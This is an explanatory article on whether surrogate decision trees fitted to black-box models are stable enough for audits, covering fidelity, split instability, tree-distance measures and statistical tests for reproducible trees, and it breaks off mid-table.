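# Are surrogate-tree explanations of black-box models stable enough for safety audits?

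## What is a surrogate tree, and what would an audit use it for?

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that an analyst trains to imitate another model, in the hope that people will be able to understand the tree. The other model is usually a black box, which returns an answer for any input without a usable account of how it got there. The owner may keep the workings secret, as the sellers of many credit and crime-risk scores do, or the workings may be open but consist of millions of numerical weights that a reader can't interpret. In both cases an auditor may still be able to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, and training a surrogate tree is one way to turn those records into something people can read.

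Financial supervisors are one group with reason to want such explanations. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, explains that a supervisor who cannot see how a model turns inputs into outputs will struggle to check that a firm complies with the rules, and may miss unlawful discrimination or underpriced risk. The paper also warns that existing explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. How far this general warning applies to surrogate trees depends on how the analyst builds the tree and what the auditor says about it.

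### Reading a tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, usually about one feature of the input at a time. The first question, at the top or root of the tree, might be whether a loan applicant earns less than 30,000 a year. Each answer leads down one of two branches, either to another question or to a leaf, which holds a prediction. Each path from root to leaf is therefore a rule, as State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) put it in *REASONX*, a tool for querying such trees. For example, one rule might be to refuse the loan if the applicant earns less than 30,000 and has defaulted before.

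An auditor can compare a rule like that with a lending policy or a discrimination statute without knowing any machine learning, which is most of the appeal of a surrogate tree. That appeal shrinks as the tree grows. A tree four levels deep holds at most 15 questions, while one fifteen levels deep can hold thousands. State and colleagues call decision trees intelligible, except when they are large.

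### Fitting a tree to a model's answers

The analyst can use past records as inputs if they include the audited model's answers. Otherwise the analyst generates artificial inputs, called a pseudo-sample, and queries the model for its answer to each one. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) draws its pseudo-sample from a smoothed estimate of the real data's distribution. A pseudo-sample can be as large as the number of queries the analyst can make. The tree is learning only the model's behaviour, so the analyst doesn't need to know what happened to the people in the data, such as whether a borrower repaid.

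Next comes the fitting. The algorithm tries every candidate question at the root and keeps the one that best separates the model's answers. A common yardstick is the Gini index, which measures how mixed a group is:

$$G = 1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group to which the model gave answer $k$. The index equals the chance that two random members of the group (drawn with replacement) got different answers. It is 0 when the model treated everyone alike and 0.5 when two answers divide the group evenly.

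Take an invented lender whose model refuses 40 of 100 applicants, and two questions that might go at the root:

| Group | Applicants | Refused | Approved | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.480 |
| Income below 30,000 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Income 30,000 or more | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0.278 |
| Under two years in current job | 45 | 32 | 13 | 0.411 |
| Two years or more in current job | 55 | 8 | 47 | 0.249 |

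To score the income question, the algorithm weights its two groups by size: 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.278 = 0.317, an improvement of 0.163 on the starting 0.480. The job question leaves 0.322, so the algorithm chooses income, though a fresh sample could easily reverse a margin this small. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each of the two new groups. The split is called greedy because the algorithm takes the best immediate improvement and does not go back to check whether another root would have led to a better tree.

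Last, the analyst measures fidelity, which is how closely the tree's outputs match the audited model's on a stated set of inputs, preferably inputs that the fitting did not use. With $f$ for the audited model, $T$ for the tree and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the test inputs,

$$\text{fidelity}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[T(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If the lender's tree stops after the income question, it refuses everyone below 30,000 and approves the rest. That matches the model on 30 + 50 of the 100 applicants, so fidelity is 80%. (A "tree" that approved everybody would score 60%, so the bare percentage flatters.) When the model returns a score and not a category, analysts often report R², roughly the share of the variation in the model's scores that the surrogate reproduces.

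Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. A faithful surrogate of a bad model will also be bad, as it should be for an audit. Less obviously, a surrogate can closely match a good model and still miss what makes it good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numerical outcomes. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

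Matching the model more closely also generally requires a more complex surrogate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) writes the general problem as a search for the surrogate $g$ that minimises $L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$, where $L$ measures disagreement with the audited model $h$, $R$ measures the surrogate's complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to simplicity. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gives an example of the trade-off, using surrogates that a language model wrote for 32 models of stroke outcome. These surrogates were additive formulas, not trees, and reached a mean R² of 0.976 with a median of 128 terms. A human analyst's version had 42 terms and reached 0.959.

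A surrogate tree can match some models exactly. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that compiles an ensemble of trees into one tree with identical behaviour on every possible input. But the problem is computationally hard, the method does not extend to neural networks, and most surrogates in use are approximate. The survey also reports Cynthia Rudin's objection that approximate surrogates add another layer of opacity and possible error to the model they are meant to explain.

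The other way to increase fidelity is to explain less of the model. A global surrogate imitates the model over its whole range of inputs, while a local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one case. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of that region coverage, and shows on small artificial datasets that a narrower region allows a better match at the same complexity. But in the same experiments, shrinking the region around a single case changed the weight on one feature in the linear surrogate from positive to negative, so the choice of radius decided whether the feature seemed to raise or lower the model's output. Local surrogates don't guarantee a close match either. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of ordinary local trees levels off or falls once the network under study has more than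 two or three layers.

A local tree may be enough for an auditor handling one applicant's complaint. A safety audit mostly concerns how a model behaves across everyone it will be used on, so it calls for a global tree. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) points out that a global surrogate can smooth over regions where the model behaves quite differently.

### From TREPAN to the present

The idea dates from the mid-1990s. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem in which the learner can query the network. Their follow-up, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, applied this approach to trees with an algorithm called TREPAN. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree, where few training examples arrive. At each node, TREPAN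 therefore generates artificial inputs that satisfy every condition on the path so far, labels them with the network, and picks a split only after it has at least 1,000 examples. With a cap of 15 questions per tree, fidelity on four tasks ranged from 85.7% (spotting a type of DNA sequence) to 95.9% (congressional voting records). A weakness of TREPAN was that it drew each feature separately from its own distribution, so its artificial inputs could combine values that never occur together in practice.

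An early and much-cited use of surrogates in auditing, *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), examined risk scores that the researchers could not query, using only records that already included the scores. They trained one transparent model to mimic the score and a second to predict the real outcome, then looked for differences between the two. Both were additive models, in which each feature contributes its own curve. The researchers chose these over single trees partly because it is not obvious how to compare two decision trees. The method worked on a Chicago police score, where they could check the result. The mimic gave weight to the eight features that the police said they used and none to eight others. The method did poorly on COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. No mimic of any type got its typical error below 2 points on a ten-point scale, and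 a statistical test suggested that the public data lacked features used in the score.

*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025), written with insurance pricing in mind, describes decision trees as widely used global surrogates. Much of the 2026 work instead builds trees to make predictions or decisions directly. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) distils a language model's knowledge into trees that classify tabular data. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) has a tree take over decisions from a language-model supervisor wherever the supervisor has repeatedly confirmed the tree's rule, and one advantage it cites is that people can print and audit the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts neural control policies into trees and then trims them. *J-Miner* (2026) is closer to an audit because it recovers compact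 rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers. Sixteen variables taken from inside the model are enough to match 88.8% of its decisions on average.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) probably describes the most direct safety use of surrogate trees. Farooq and Iqbal trained trees to copy the neural networks that steer a small drone swarm, then passed the trees to a model checker, software that computes the probability of events such as a collision. The trees matched 97.9% of the networks' actions, and each tree contained about 1,800 questions.

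### Two claims an auditor might make

Nobody will read 1,800 questions as a drone's reasons, but Farooq and Iqbal only need the tree to do what the network does. They checked this by running the original networks in simulation, where the safety figures came within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees. This supports a predictive claim, that the tree predicts what the model will do, whereas an auditor often wants an explanatory claim, that the tree shows why the model does it.

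Fidelity is direct evidence for the predictive claim, as long as the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. That condition can fail unexpectedly. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched the outputs of a neural controller when both received the same recorded states of a pole balancing on a cart. When the tree controlled the cart itself, it kept the pole up but switched the force rapidly back and forth, whereas the network had varied it smoothly.

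Even high fidelity is not enough to support the explanatory claim. Suppose the lender's model uses only postcode and refuses everyone from certain districts, where incomes are low. The auditor works from past records that omit the address, and a tree that splits on income might agree with the model on 95% of them. But if a refused applicant earned a high enough salary at the same address, the tree's prediction would change and the model's would not. An auditor who wrote "this model refuses people because they earn too little" would have the reason wrong and would miss the discrimination.

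Better data and more queries would expose that mistake, but they would not prevent every misreading of a tree. Suppose the model refuses an applicant only if income is low and there was an earlier default. One tree can split on income first and another on the default first, and both match the model on every possible input. The model's behaviour does not determine which split is at the root, so the root does not show which feature most influences the model's decisions.

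In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two claims, using one language model, rather than a tree, as the surrogate for another. They gave eleven models the same yes/no reading questions and compared how strongly each leaned towards yes. The median squared correlation across pairs of models was 0.718. To test which parts of the input affect each model's answer, they then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and compared how far each deletion moved the answer. The median fell to 0.451. The gap narrowed when they separated questions by their true answer, and it reversed where both models were right, so some of the original agreement was only agreement on the correct answer. This is another reason for auditors to be cautious about a single pooled fidelity score.

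Zhou and colleagues had drawn much the same line for trees. If a tree replaces the model and makes the decisions itself, one can fairly present it as the explanation of those decisions, even if chance had a hand in its shape. If people want to learn the reasoning of the original model from it, the explanation has to be reproducible. Reproducibility is one of four things that an auditor needs beyond a good fidelity score:

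1. The tree comes out the same when the analyst fits it again on a new sample. If the root moves from income to job tenure, at least one of the two accounts owed something to luck.
2. No rival tree fits almost as well while giving different reasons (statisticians call this the Rashomon effect). In the loan example the income question alone matches 80 of the model's 100 answers, and the job question alone matches 79.
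3. The tree covers the rare cases that matter. One of the faults that Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models reversed the effect of being unconscious, and it changed the prediction for about 1% of patients. A tree that missed it completely would lose about one percentage point of fidelity at most.
4. The account still holds after the owner updates the model. Lending Club, one of the companies whose scores Tan and colleagues examined, said that it refreshed its models periodically.

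The predictive claim doesn't need the first two. A tree that changes shape at every refit may still predict the model's outputs well each time. Rare cases and updates are a problem for both claims, because a tree that is wrong about unconscious patients, or about the current version of the model, also fails at prediction.

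## Why can the same model yield different trees?

An analyst who fits a surrogate tree to the lender's model twice, with a new pseudo-sample each time, may get two different trees even though the model hasn't changed. The greedy algorithm takes the top-scoring split however narrow the margin. When two splits score almost the same, random variation in the pseudo-sample determines which one is chosen, and every split below it depends on that choice.

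### A near tie at the root

Suppose that one split would reduce the Gini index by 0.120 on an unlimited supply of inputs, and another by 0.118. On a finite pseudo-sample the analyst sees only estimates of these gains. Zhou and colleagues showed that in large samples the estimated difference between two splits is roughly normally distributed around the true difference, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to the sample size $n$. The worse split therefore comes out ahead with probability

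$$P(\text{worse split wins}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference per observation, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 0.002$ and $\sigma = 0.3$, the formula gives:

| Pseudo-sample size | Worse split wins | Two refits pick different splits |
|---|---|---|
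| 1,000 | 42% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 3% |

With 1,000 inputs, the choice of root is close to a coin toss. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the gap between the splits quadruples the sample the analyst needs for the same reliability. When splits tie exactly, the choice keeps jumping among them however many inputs the analyst generates. Lu and Lee (2022) call this split oscillation in *Distillation Decision Tree*.

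### How one change spreads

The root split determines which inputs each branch receives. If the root splits on income, the algorithm looks for the next best splits among low earners and high earners separately, whereas a split on job tenure makes it search among recent hires and long-serving staff. Because these groups contain different people, the best splits can differ at every level below. Even a slightly different threshold on the same feature sends some inputs down the other branch. Lu and Lee point out that this variation grows with depth, so a small shift at the root may change which feature the tree uses several levels below.

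The chance of getting a different tree also grows with the number of splits. A full tree with three levels of questions has seven splits. If each split repeats with probability 0.95, and we assume the splits are independent, the whole tree repeats with probability 0.95⁷, or about 70%. That probability falls to about 46% for 15 splits and 20% for 31.

Treating the splits as independent is a simplification, because a 95% chance for a lower split only makes sense if the splits above it have repeated. Otherwise, the algorithm is dividing a different group of inputs. A constant 95% is also too high for the lower splits if the analyst draws only one pseudo-sample, because fewer inputs reach them. Of 100,000 inputs at the root, a node three levels down receives 12,500 on average, and the near tie described earlier would go the wrong way there 23% of the time instead of 2%. TREPAN reduces this problem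 by generating fresh inputs at each node, and later methods use statistical tests to decide how many more to generate.

Without such tests, the results can be worse than the 20% figure suggests. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, on each of eight datasets. They then fitted 100 trees of up to 31 splits to each forest, each on a new pseudo-sample nine times the size of the training data. On five of the datasets, all 100 trees were different. The most repeatable dataset, which had only six features, still produced 70 distinct trees. The count was strict, treating two trees as the same only if they matched in both feature and threshold at every split.

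### Where the variation comes from

The forest stayed fixed, so all of that variation came from the pseudo-sample. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) calls it Monte Carlo variability, and an analyst can reduce it by querying the model more.

More queries cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the audited model's training data. If the lender had collected its records in a different year, it would have a somewhat different model, and even a perfectly reproducible surrogate might differ too. Zhou, Xu and Hooker note that only more training data can reduce this uncertainty. An auditor certifying the exact model now in use can ignore it, but it matters if the report makes claims about how models of this kind make decisions, or must remain valid after the owner retrains the model.

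Even without randomness, the analyst's choices of algorithm, depth and input distribution can change the tree. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who has a low income or an earlier default, and that the two conditions are unrelated in the pseudo-sample. Under the Gini index, the better root is whichever condition is more common. An analyst who samples from the general public might get income at the root, while one who samples from people with troubled credit histories might get the earlier default. Both trees are correct, and each would come out the same on every refit. Analysts can guard against this only by stating the input distribution and trying others.

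### What counts as the same tree?

The simplest measure of structural stability is the share of refits that give an identical tree, which depends on what counts as identical. Zhou, Xu and Hooker require the same feature at each split but let the thresholds differ. Lu and Lee separately report how often refits choose each feature at a node and how widely the threshold varies when the feature is the same. The choice of feature matters more for most audits, because refusing people with incomes below 30,000 is much the same finding as refusing those below 31,000, whereas income and job tenure are different reasons for refusal.

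A yes/no count also scores two trees that differ in one minor split the same as two with nothing in common. Distance measures between trees avoid this, but each has flaws. One common measure compares only which features the two trees use. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) points out that this ignores thresholds and gives a distance of zero whenever both trees use every feature. Some more detailed measures instead report a difference between trees that apply the same tests in a different order and make identical decisions.

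Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, get round the ordering problem by treating a tree as a collection of root-to-leaf rules. For numerical features, the distance between rules $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=\sum_{j}\frac{|u_j^p-u_j^q|+|l_j^p-l_j^q|}{2(u_j-l_j)}+\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[k^p\neq k^q]$$

where $u_j^p$ and $l_j^p$ are the upper and lower limits that rule $p$ sets on feature $j$, $u_j - l_j$ is the feature's full range, $k^p$ is the rule's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for different predictions. If incomes run from 0 to 100,000, "refuse below 30,000" and "refuse below 35,000" are 0.025 apart. The method then pairs up the rules of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible, and adds a penalty for any rule left over.

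Another approach ignores structure and measures how often two refits give the same prediction. Fidelity is a poor substitute for this. The income and job questions in the loan example have almost equal fidelity (80% and 79%), but they could give different predictions for as few as 5 or as many as 41 of the 100 applicants.

A tree's structure can change between fits even when its predictions stay stable. Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Prediction*, fitted trees to data on 3,683 people from a US health survey, predicting a marker of blood sugar from nine features. They refitted ordinary trees and a type built for stability on different subsets of the data. The predictions of the two types were about equally stable, with the ordinary trees very slightly ahead. But the ordinary trees always used two features, never used two others, and varied considerably in which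 of the remaining five they used. The stable type used the same seven features every time.

Predictions that are stable on average can still vary for individual people. In *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, Cavus (2026) simulated 200 alternative sets of outcomes for each of three credit and marketing datasets and refitted a tree to each set. Changes in the tree's structure contributed 7 to 15 times as much variance to individual predictions as noise within the leaves. On the least stable dataset, the structural changes alone produced a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in a person's predicted probability. Surrogate trees may well be more stable, because the trees in this study learned from noisy outcomes, while an audited model usually gives the same answer for the same input.

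None of these scores measures quality. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020) observes that a tree with only one split may have the same split every time and still be inaccurate if a tree needs three levels to fit the data.

### Four algorithms on the same task

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the choice of algorithm matters. It compares four algorithms that build model-based trees, in which each leaf holds a small linear formula instead of a single answer. SLIM tries every feature and threshold, much like the ordinary greedy algorithm. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to choose the feature, then look for a threshold.

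The researchers simulated data with three or four features, used 1,000 cases for training and 500 for testing, and repeated each setting 100 times. In one scenario, the effect of one numerical feature changed smoothly with the value of another. When the audited model was XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small trees, the surrogates came out as follows:

| Algorithm | Mean number of leaves | Range over 100 runs | Fidelity (R² on test data) |
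|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 11–15 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 11–17 | 0.990 |

An auditor could not tell from fidelity alone that SLIM had produced a tree with 8 leaves in one run and 17 in another. The stopping rule made an even bigger difference. These SLIM trees stopped growing when the best split improved the fit by less than 5%. Raising that cutoff to 15% cut the average tree to 2.3 leaves, while fidelity fell only to 0.963.

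Herbinger and colleagues used the Rand index to compare how the trees divided up the cases. The index is the share of all pairs of cases on which two trees agree about whether both cases belong in the same leaf. They calculated it only for trees with equal numbers of leaves. In the smooth scenario, MOB and CTree were more stable than the other two methods when the trees were small. This advantage faded in larger trees and did not appear when the audited model was linear.

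The ranking on tree size reversed in a second scenario, where the data fell into four distinct groups, each with its own linear formula. With the same 5% cutoff, SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves in every run. MOB and CTree tended to split on a different feature and needed many more leaves to compensate, and their trees varied widely in size. In a third scenario, which mixed smooth effects with distinct groups, SLIM and GUIDE were slightly more faithful for their size, but MOB and CTree divided the cases more consistently.

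Herbinger and colleagues accordingly recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree where numerical features interact smoothly. This advice is hard for an auditor to apply, because they may not know how the model combines its features until the audit is done. The simulations were also small. The accuracy of the audited models varied between runs, so the results seem to mix pseudo-sample variation with variation in the training data.

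### Choosing a tree for its stability

Bertsimas and Digalakis consider a different setting, in which a hospital retrains a tree as patient records accumulate and doctors will lose trust in it if it changes completely. Their method fits many trees, with various depths and leaf sizes, to resampled versions of the early data, then does the same with the full data. It scores each tree in the second collection on its average distance from the trees in the first and on its AUC on held-out patients (the probability that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't). The method discards any tree if another is better on one score and at least as good on the other. About five usually remain, and the analyst chooses among them.

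In an example with sarcoma patients, a tree built in the usual way on half the data had four levels and used five features. Rebuilt on all the data, it had two levels and used two features. The distance between these trees was 11.21% of the maximum possible for their depth. This is larger than it sounds, because in a separate test, moving thresholds by half of their range on average produced a distance of only 12.5%. When the trees were chosen for stability instead, both used the same features, one threshold shifted slightly, and the distance was 0.18%.

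Across six medical case studies, the abstract reports a 38% improvement in stability with a 4.6% loss of predictive power. Both figures compare the most stable of the remaining trees with the most accurate, so they don't measure the improvement over ordinary trees. The 38% is also partly a result of selection, because the stable tree was chosen for its small distance and the improvement was then measured by that same distance. The trade-off looks better against ordinary trees, because the most stable tree had a higher average AUC than they did in three of the six studies. However, it still had 43.5 nodes on average, which is a lot to read.

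These trees predicted patients' outcomes, but an auditor could adapt the method by replacing the outcomes with the audited model's answers and AUC with fidelity. The method would then select a typical tree from a varied collection, but another pseudo-sample might lead to a different choice.

Later work has tried to build stability into the tree itself. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (2024) describes an algorithm, Keep-Regrow, that keeps some parts of an existing tree when new data arrive and regrows others to improve accuracy, so that people have less to recheck. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested stable trees called artificial representative trees, which were first developed as surrogates for random forests. The algorithm builds each tree from splits in the forest, adding at each step the split that brings the new tree closest on average to the forest's trees. On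 almost all of 21 benchmark datasets, these trees were more consistent than ordinary ones in the features they used, though slightly less accurate on some. But the researchers built the trees to match the forest's choice of features and then also measured stability by choice of features, which ignores where in the tree each split appears.

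## Can larger samples and statistical tests make the tree reproducible?

An analyst fitting a surrogate tree can generate more data when two splits score about the same, because the audited model will return an answer for any input. People fitting other decision trees usually have a fixed dataset. A hospital with 836 patient records, for example, can't produce another hundred thousand to choose between two splits. The surrogate's sample size is limited by computing time and by what the model's owner charges or permits, and these limits may be severe for a large language model.

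The analyst still has to decide how many inputs to generate. A few hundred may be enough when one split is much better than the alternatives, but a near tie can require millions. One big sample drawn at the start wastes inputs on the easy splits and may leave too few for the lower ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore run a statistical test at every split and keep generating inputs there until one candidate is clearly ahead. They call the result an approximation tree.

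### Testing one split at a time

At each node, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the candidate splits, using only the real training records that reach the node. For each feature, the candidate thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values in those records.
2. Generate a first batch of inputs by adding random noise to the same records. Keep the inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to the node, and query the audited model for the probability it gives to each answer.
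3. Score every candidate with the Gini index and find the leader.
4. For each rival, estimate the probability that it would beat the leader on a fresh pseudo-sample of the same size.
5. Add up those probabilities. If the total is below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%, accept the leader. If not, generate more inputs and go back to step 3.

Two trees can match exactly if the candidate thresholds are fixed in advance. Thresholds taken from the pseudo-sample would shift slightly with every new draw, so hardly any two trees would match exactly.

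Step 4 relies on the earlier normal approximation for the difference between two splits, with $\delta$ and $\sigma$ as before. The approximation comes from the central limit theorem, which applies to averages over many independent observations. A split's Gini index depends on a few such averages (the share of inputs in each branch and the model's mean answer there). Both splits use the same inputs, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and $\sigma$ accounts for this.

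Suppose the leader is ahead by $d$ on a pseudo-sample of size $n$, and by $d^*$ on a fresh sample of the same size. Both leads vary around $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and $d^* - d$ has mean zero and variance $2\sigma^2/n$. An analyst who knows $d$ but not $\delta$ can therefore predict the next result as

$$d^* \sim N\left(d,\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

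and estimate the chance that the order reverses as

$$P(d^* < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

To keep this below a tolerance $\alpha$, the fraction in the brackets has to exceed $z$, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5%). Rearranging gives the sample size:

$$n > \frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

The 2018 preprint by Zhou and colleagues contains a misprint that affects anyone programming the test from it. The better split has the lower index, so the leader's index minus the rival's is negative, but the preprint omits the minus sign on the other side of the inequality. As printed, the test would accept any lead, however small.

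### What a near tie costs

In the earlier example, one split improves the Gini index by 0.120 and another by 0.118, with $\sigma = 0.3$. At the 5% level, the rule requires about 122,000 inputs. Half of these are needed only because the analyst doesn't know the true gap. If the analyst knew it was 0.002, 61,000 inputs would be enough to hold the chance of picking the worse split to 5%. With 122,000, the chance is about 1%.

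The analyst has to estimate the gap while sampling, and early estimates are poor. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the observed gap is about 0.0095, nearly five times the gap itself. If the first batch shows a gap of 0.010, the rule gives a sample size of about 4,900. With that many inputs, the observed gap might fall to 0.004, and the rule would then give about 30,000. The algorithm usually needs several such rounds, and each gives the worse split another small chance to pass by luck. At 1,000 inputs, the worse split would need a lead of 0.022 to pass, which happens about 0.6% of the time.

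Real nodes have many candidates. Step 5 adds up the rivals' separate chances of overtaking the leader because the chance that at least one does so can't exceed that sum (the Bonferroni bound). With 1,000 equally close rivals, keeping the sum to 5% allows each only a 0.005% chance of overtaking. That raises $z$ from 1.645 to 3.89 and multiplies the required sample size by (3.89/1.645)², or about 5.6.

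| True gap in Gini index | Inputs needed, one rival | Inputs needed, 1,000 equally close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,200 | 6,800 |
| 0.002 | 122,000 | 680,000 |
| 0.0002 | 12 million | 68 million |

A gap one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many samples, so one very close rival raises the required sample size far more than a thousand moderately close ones do. Even the factor of 5.6 is too high, because most candidates are far behind the leader and the algorithm discards them after a round or two. Neighbouring thresholds on the same feature also tend to do well or badly together, which the sum doesn't account for.

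No sample can settle an exact tie, so the analyst caps the number of inputs per split. If the algorithm reaches the cap, it picks whichever candidate is ahead. A finished tree can therefore contain both splits that passed the test and splits chosen at the cap, and readers can't tell them apart unless the analyst marks them.

### How often the trees repeat

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with five features, designed to follow a nearly tree-shaped pattern. They trained one random forest on 1,000 cases and fitted 100 five-layer trees to it at each of three caps on the number of inputs per split. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the cap was a million, which is a lot for data that suited the method so well. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases, and raising the cap did not significantly change this rate.

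They then used the eight real datasets on which ordinary surrogate trees had almost never repeated. The trees again had up to 31 splits, with a tolerance of 10% and a cap of 500,000 inputs at each split:

| Dataset | Distinct trees in 100 refits, no tests | Distinct trees, with tests | Refits giving the commonest tree, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate model | 100 | 4 | 86 |
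| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Heart monitoring of unborn babies | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

This is a big improvement, but on half the datasets an auditor who fitted the tree twice would probably still get two different trees. The tree for the cars data went from the most repeatable of the eight to the least. Exact ties between simple questions might explain this, since the cars data has so few features, but that is a guess.

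Much of the improvement comes from larger samples. For the depression data, the comparison trees had 4,500 inputs for all their splits combined, while the trees built with statistical tests could use up to 500,000 at each split. Zhou and colleagues expect the two methods would behave similarly if the ordinary method started with enough inputs to supply every node equally well. The tests help the analyst decide where more queries are needed and when to stop.

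The tolerance also applies to each split separately. If 31 splits each independently had a 10% chance of changing, the whole tree would repeat only 4% of the time. The tree repeated more often than that on every dataset, which suggests that the test is stricter than its nominal level. An auditor who wants a 5% limit for the whole tree could divide it among the 31 splits, allowing about 0.16% for each. This would require roughly 3.2 times as many inputs per split as a 5% limit on each split.

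Fidelity does not reflect these differences in reproducibility. With or without tests, the trees matched their forests on roughly 80% or more of cases. In the 2024 journal version, Zhou and colleagues varied the cap on real data and found that the trees' accuracy and fidelity stayed the same. They describe the cap as purely a reproducibility setting.

### Half a million copies of 28 patients

The depression questionnaire was one of the two best results, but it also shows a limit of extra queries. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016) already aimed to shorten such questionnaires, since a tree only needs the answers along one path. With the approximation tree, each patient answers at most five of the 88 questions, and the tree's predictions match the forest's about 90% of the time.

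Zhou and colleagues report that splits on this dataset could reach the cap of 500,000, possibly because there are so many candidate questions and cut-off values that the best ones are indistinguishable. The most common tree still appeared in 86 of 100 repeats. That is good evidence of reproducibility on its own, but it doesn't mean that every split passed its test.

The lower splits also depend on very few real patients. At one of them, only 28 of the 836 remain. The algorithm can generate half a million artificial patients at that node, but each is a noisy copy of one of those 28. The larger sample helps the algorithm identify more reliably which question best separates the forest's answers on this artificial population. It provides no further evidence that the artificial population resembles the real patients who would reach that node.

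For the experiments on real data, the researchers chose noise with a variance of about one fiftieth of each feature's range, and moved categories to a neighbouring value with probability one in seven. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues argue for adding noise rather than only resampling the records. They report fewer distinct trees and a closer match to the model with noise. But they paired noise with the approximation-tree algorithm and resampling with an ordinary tree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

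The same version includes a test on a small neural network with one hidden layer of five units. Raising the cap made the trees more reproducible there too. The split test only needs the model's answers, so it works for any type of audited model. (The paper also has a rule for when to stop growing the tree, but that one needs an estimate of how uncertain the audited model is, which random forests can supply.)

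### Testing whole trees

Testing splits one by one is limited because each test treats the splits above it as given, and no test covers the whole tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker instead compare complete trees, using a procedure they call generic distillation.

The analyst first fits an ordinary tree to each of 100 separate pseudo-samples. The procedure groups these candidate trees by structure, ignoring thresholds. It then draws another sample, measures each tree's average loss (a penalty for differing from the audited model), and keeps the best tree in each group. Finally, it tests the tree with the lowest loss overall against the best tree from every other group.

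The sample-size rule is the same as before, except that $d$ is the difference in average loss between two trees and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference per input. If the reversal probabilities add up to more than the tolerance, the procedure calculates a larger sample size and starts again with a new pool. It stops when the sum is within the tolerance or the sample reaches the cap.

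The loan example shows how this works. The income and job trees differ in fidelity by one percentage point, so with a penalty of 1 for each mismatch, $d$ is 0.01. Applicants for whom both trees are right, or both wrong, tell the analyst nothing about which is better. If the trees give different predictions for 5% of applicants, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.05 and the rule requires about 2,700 inputs. If they differ on 41%, it requires about 22,000. Two trees with similar fidelity are therefore harder to rank when they treat people very differently, which is when an auditor would most like to know which is better. (The experiments used a different penalty, cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.)

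Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested the procedure on two medical datasets, with a random forest as the audited model in each case. The trees had three levels of questions, the tolerance was 5%, and the sample could grow from 1,000 to 100,000 inputs. The table gives the share of 100 refits that produced the commonest structure:

| Dataset | Ordinary tree | Split-by-split tests | Whole-tree test |
|---|---|---|---|
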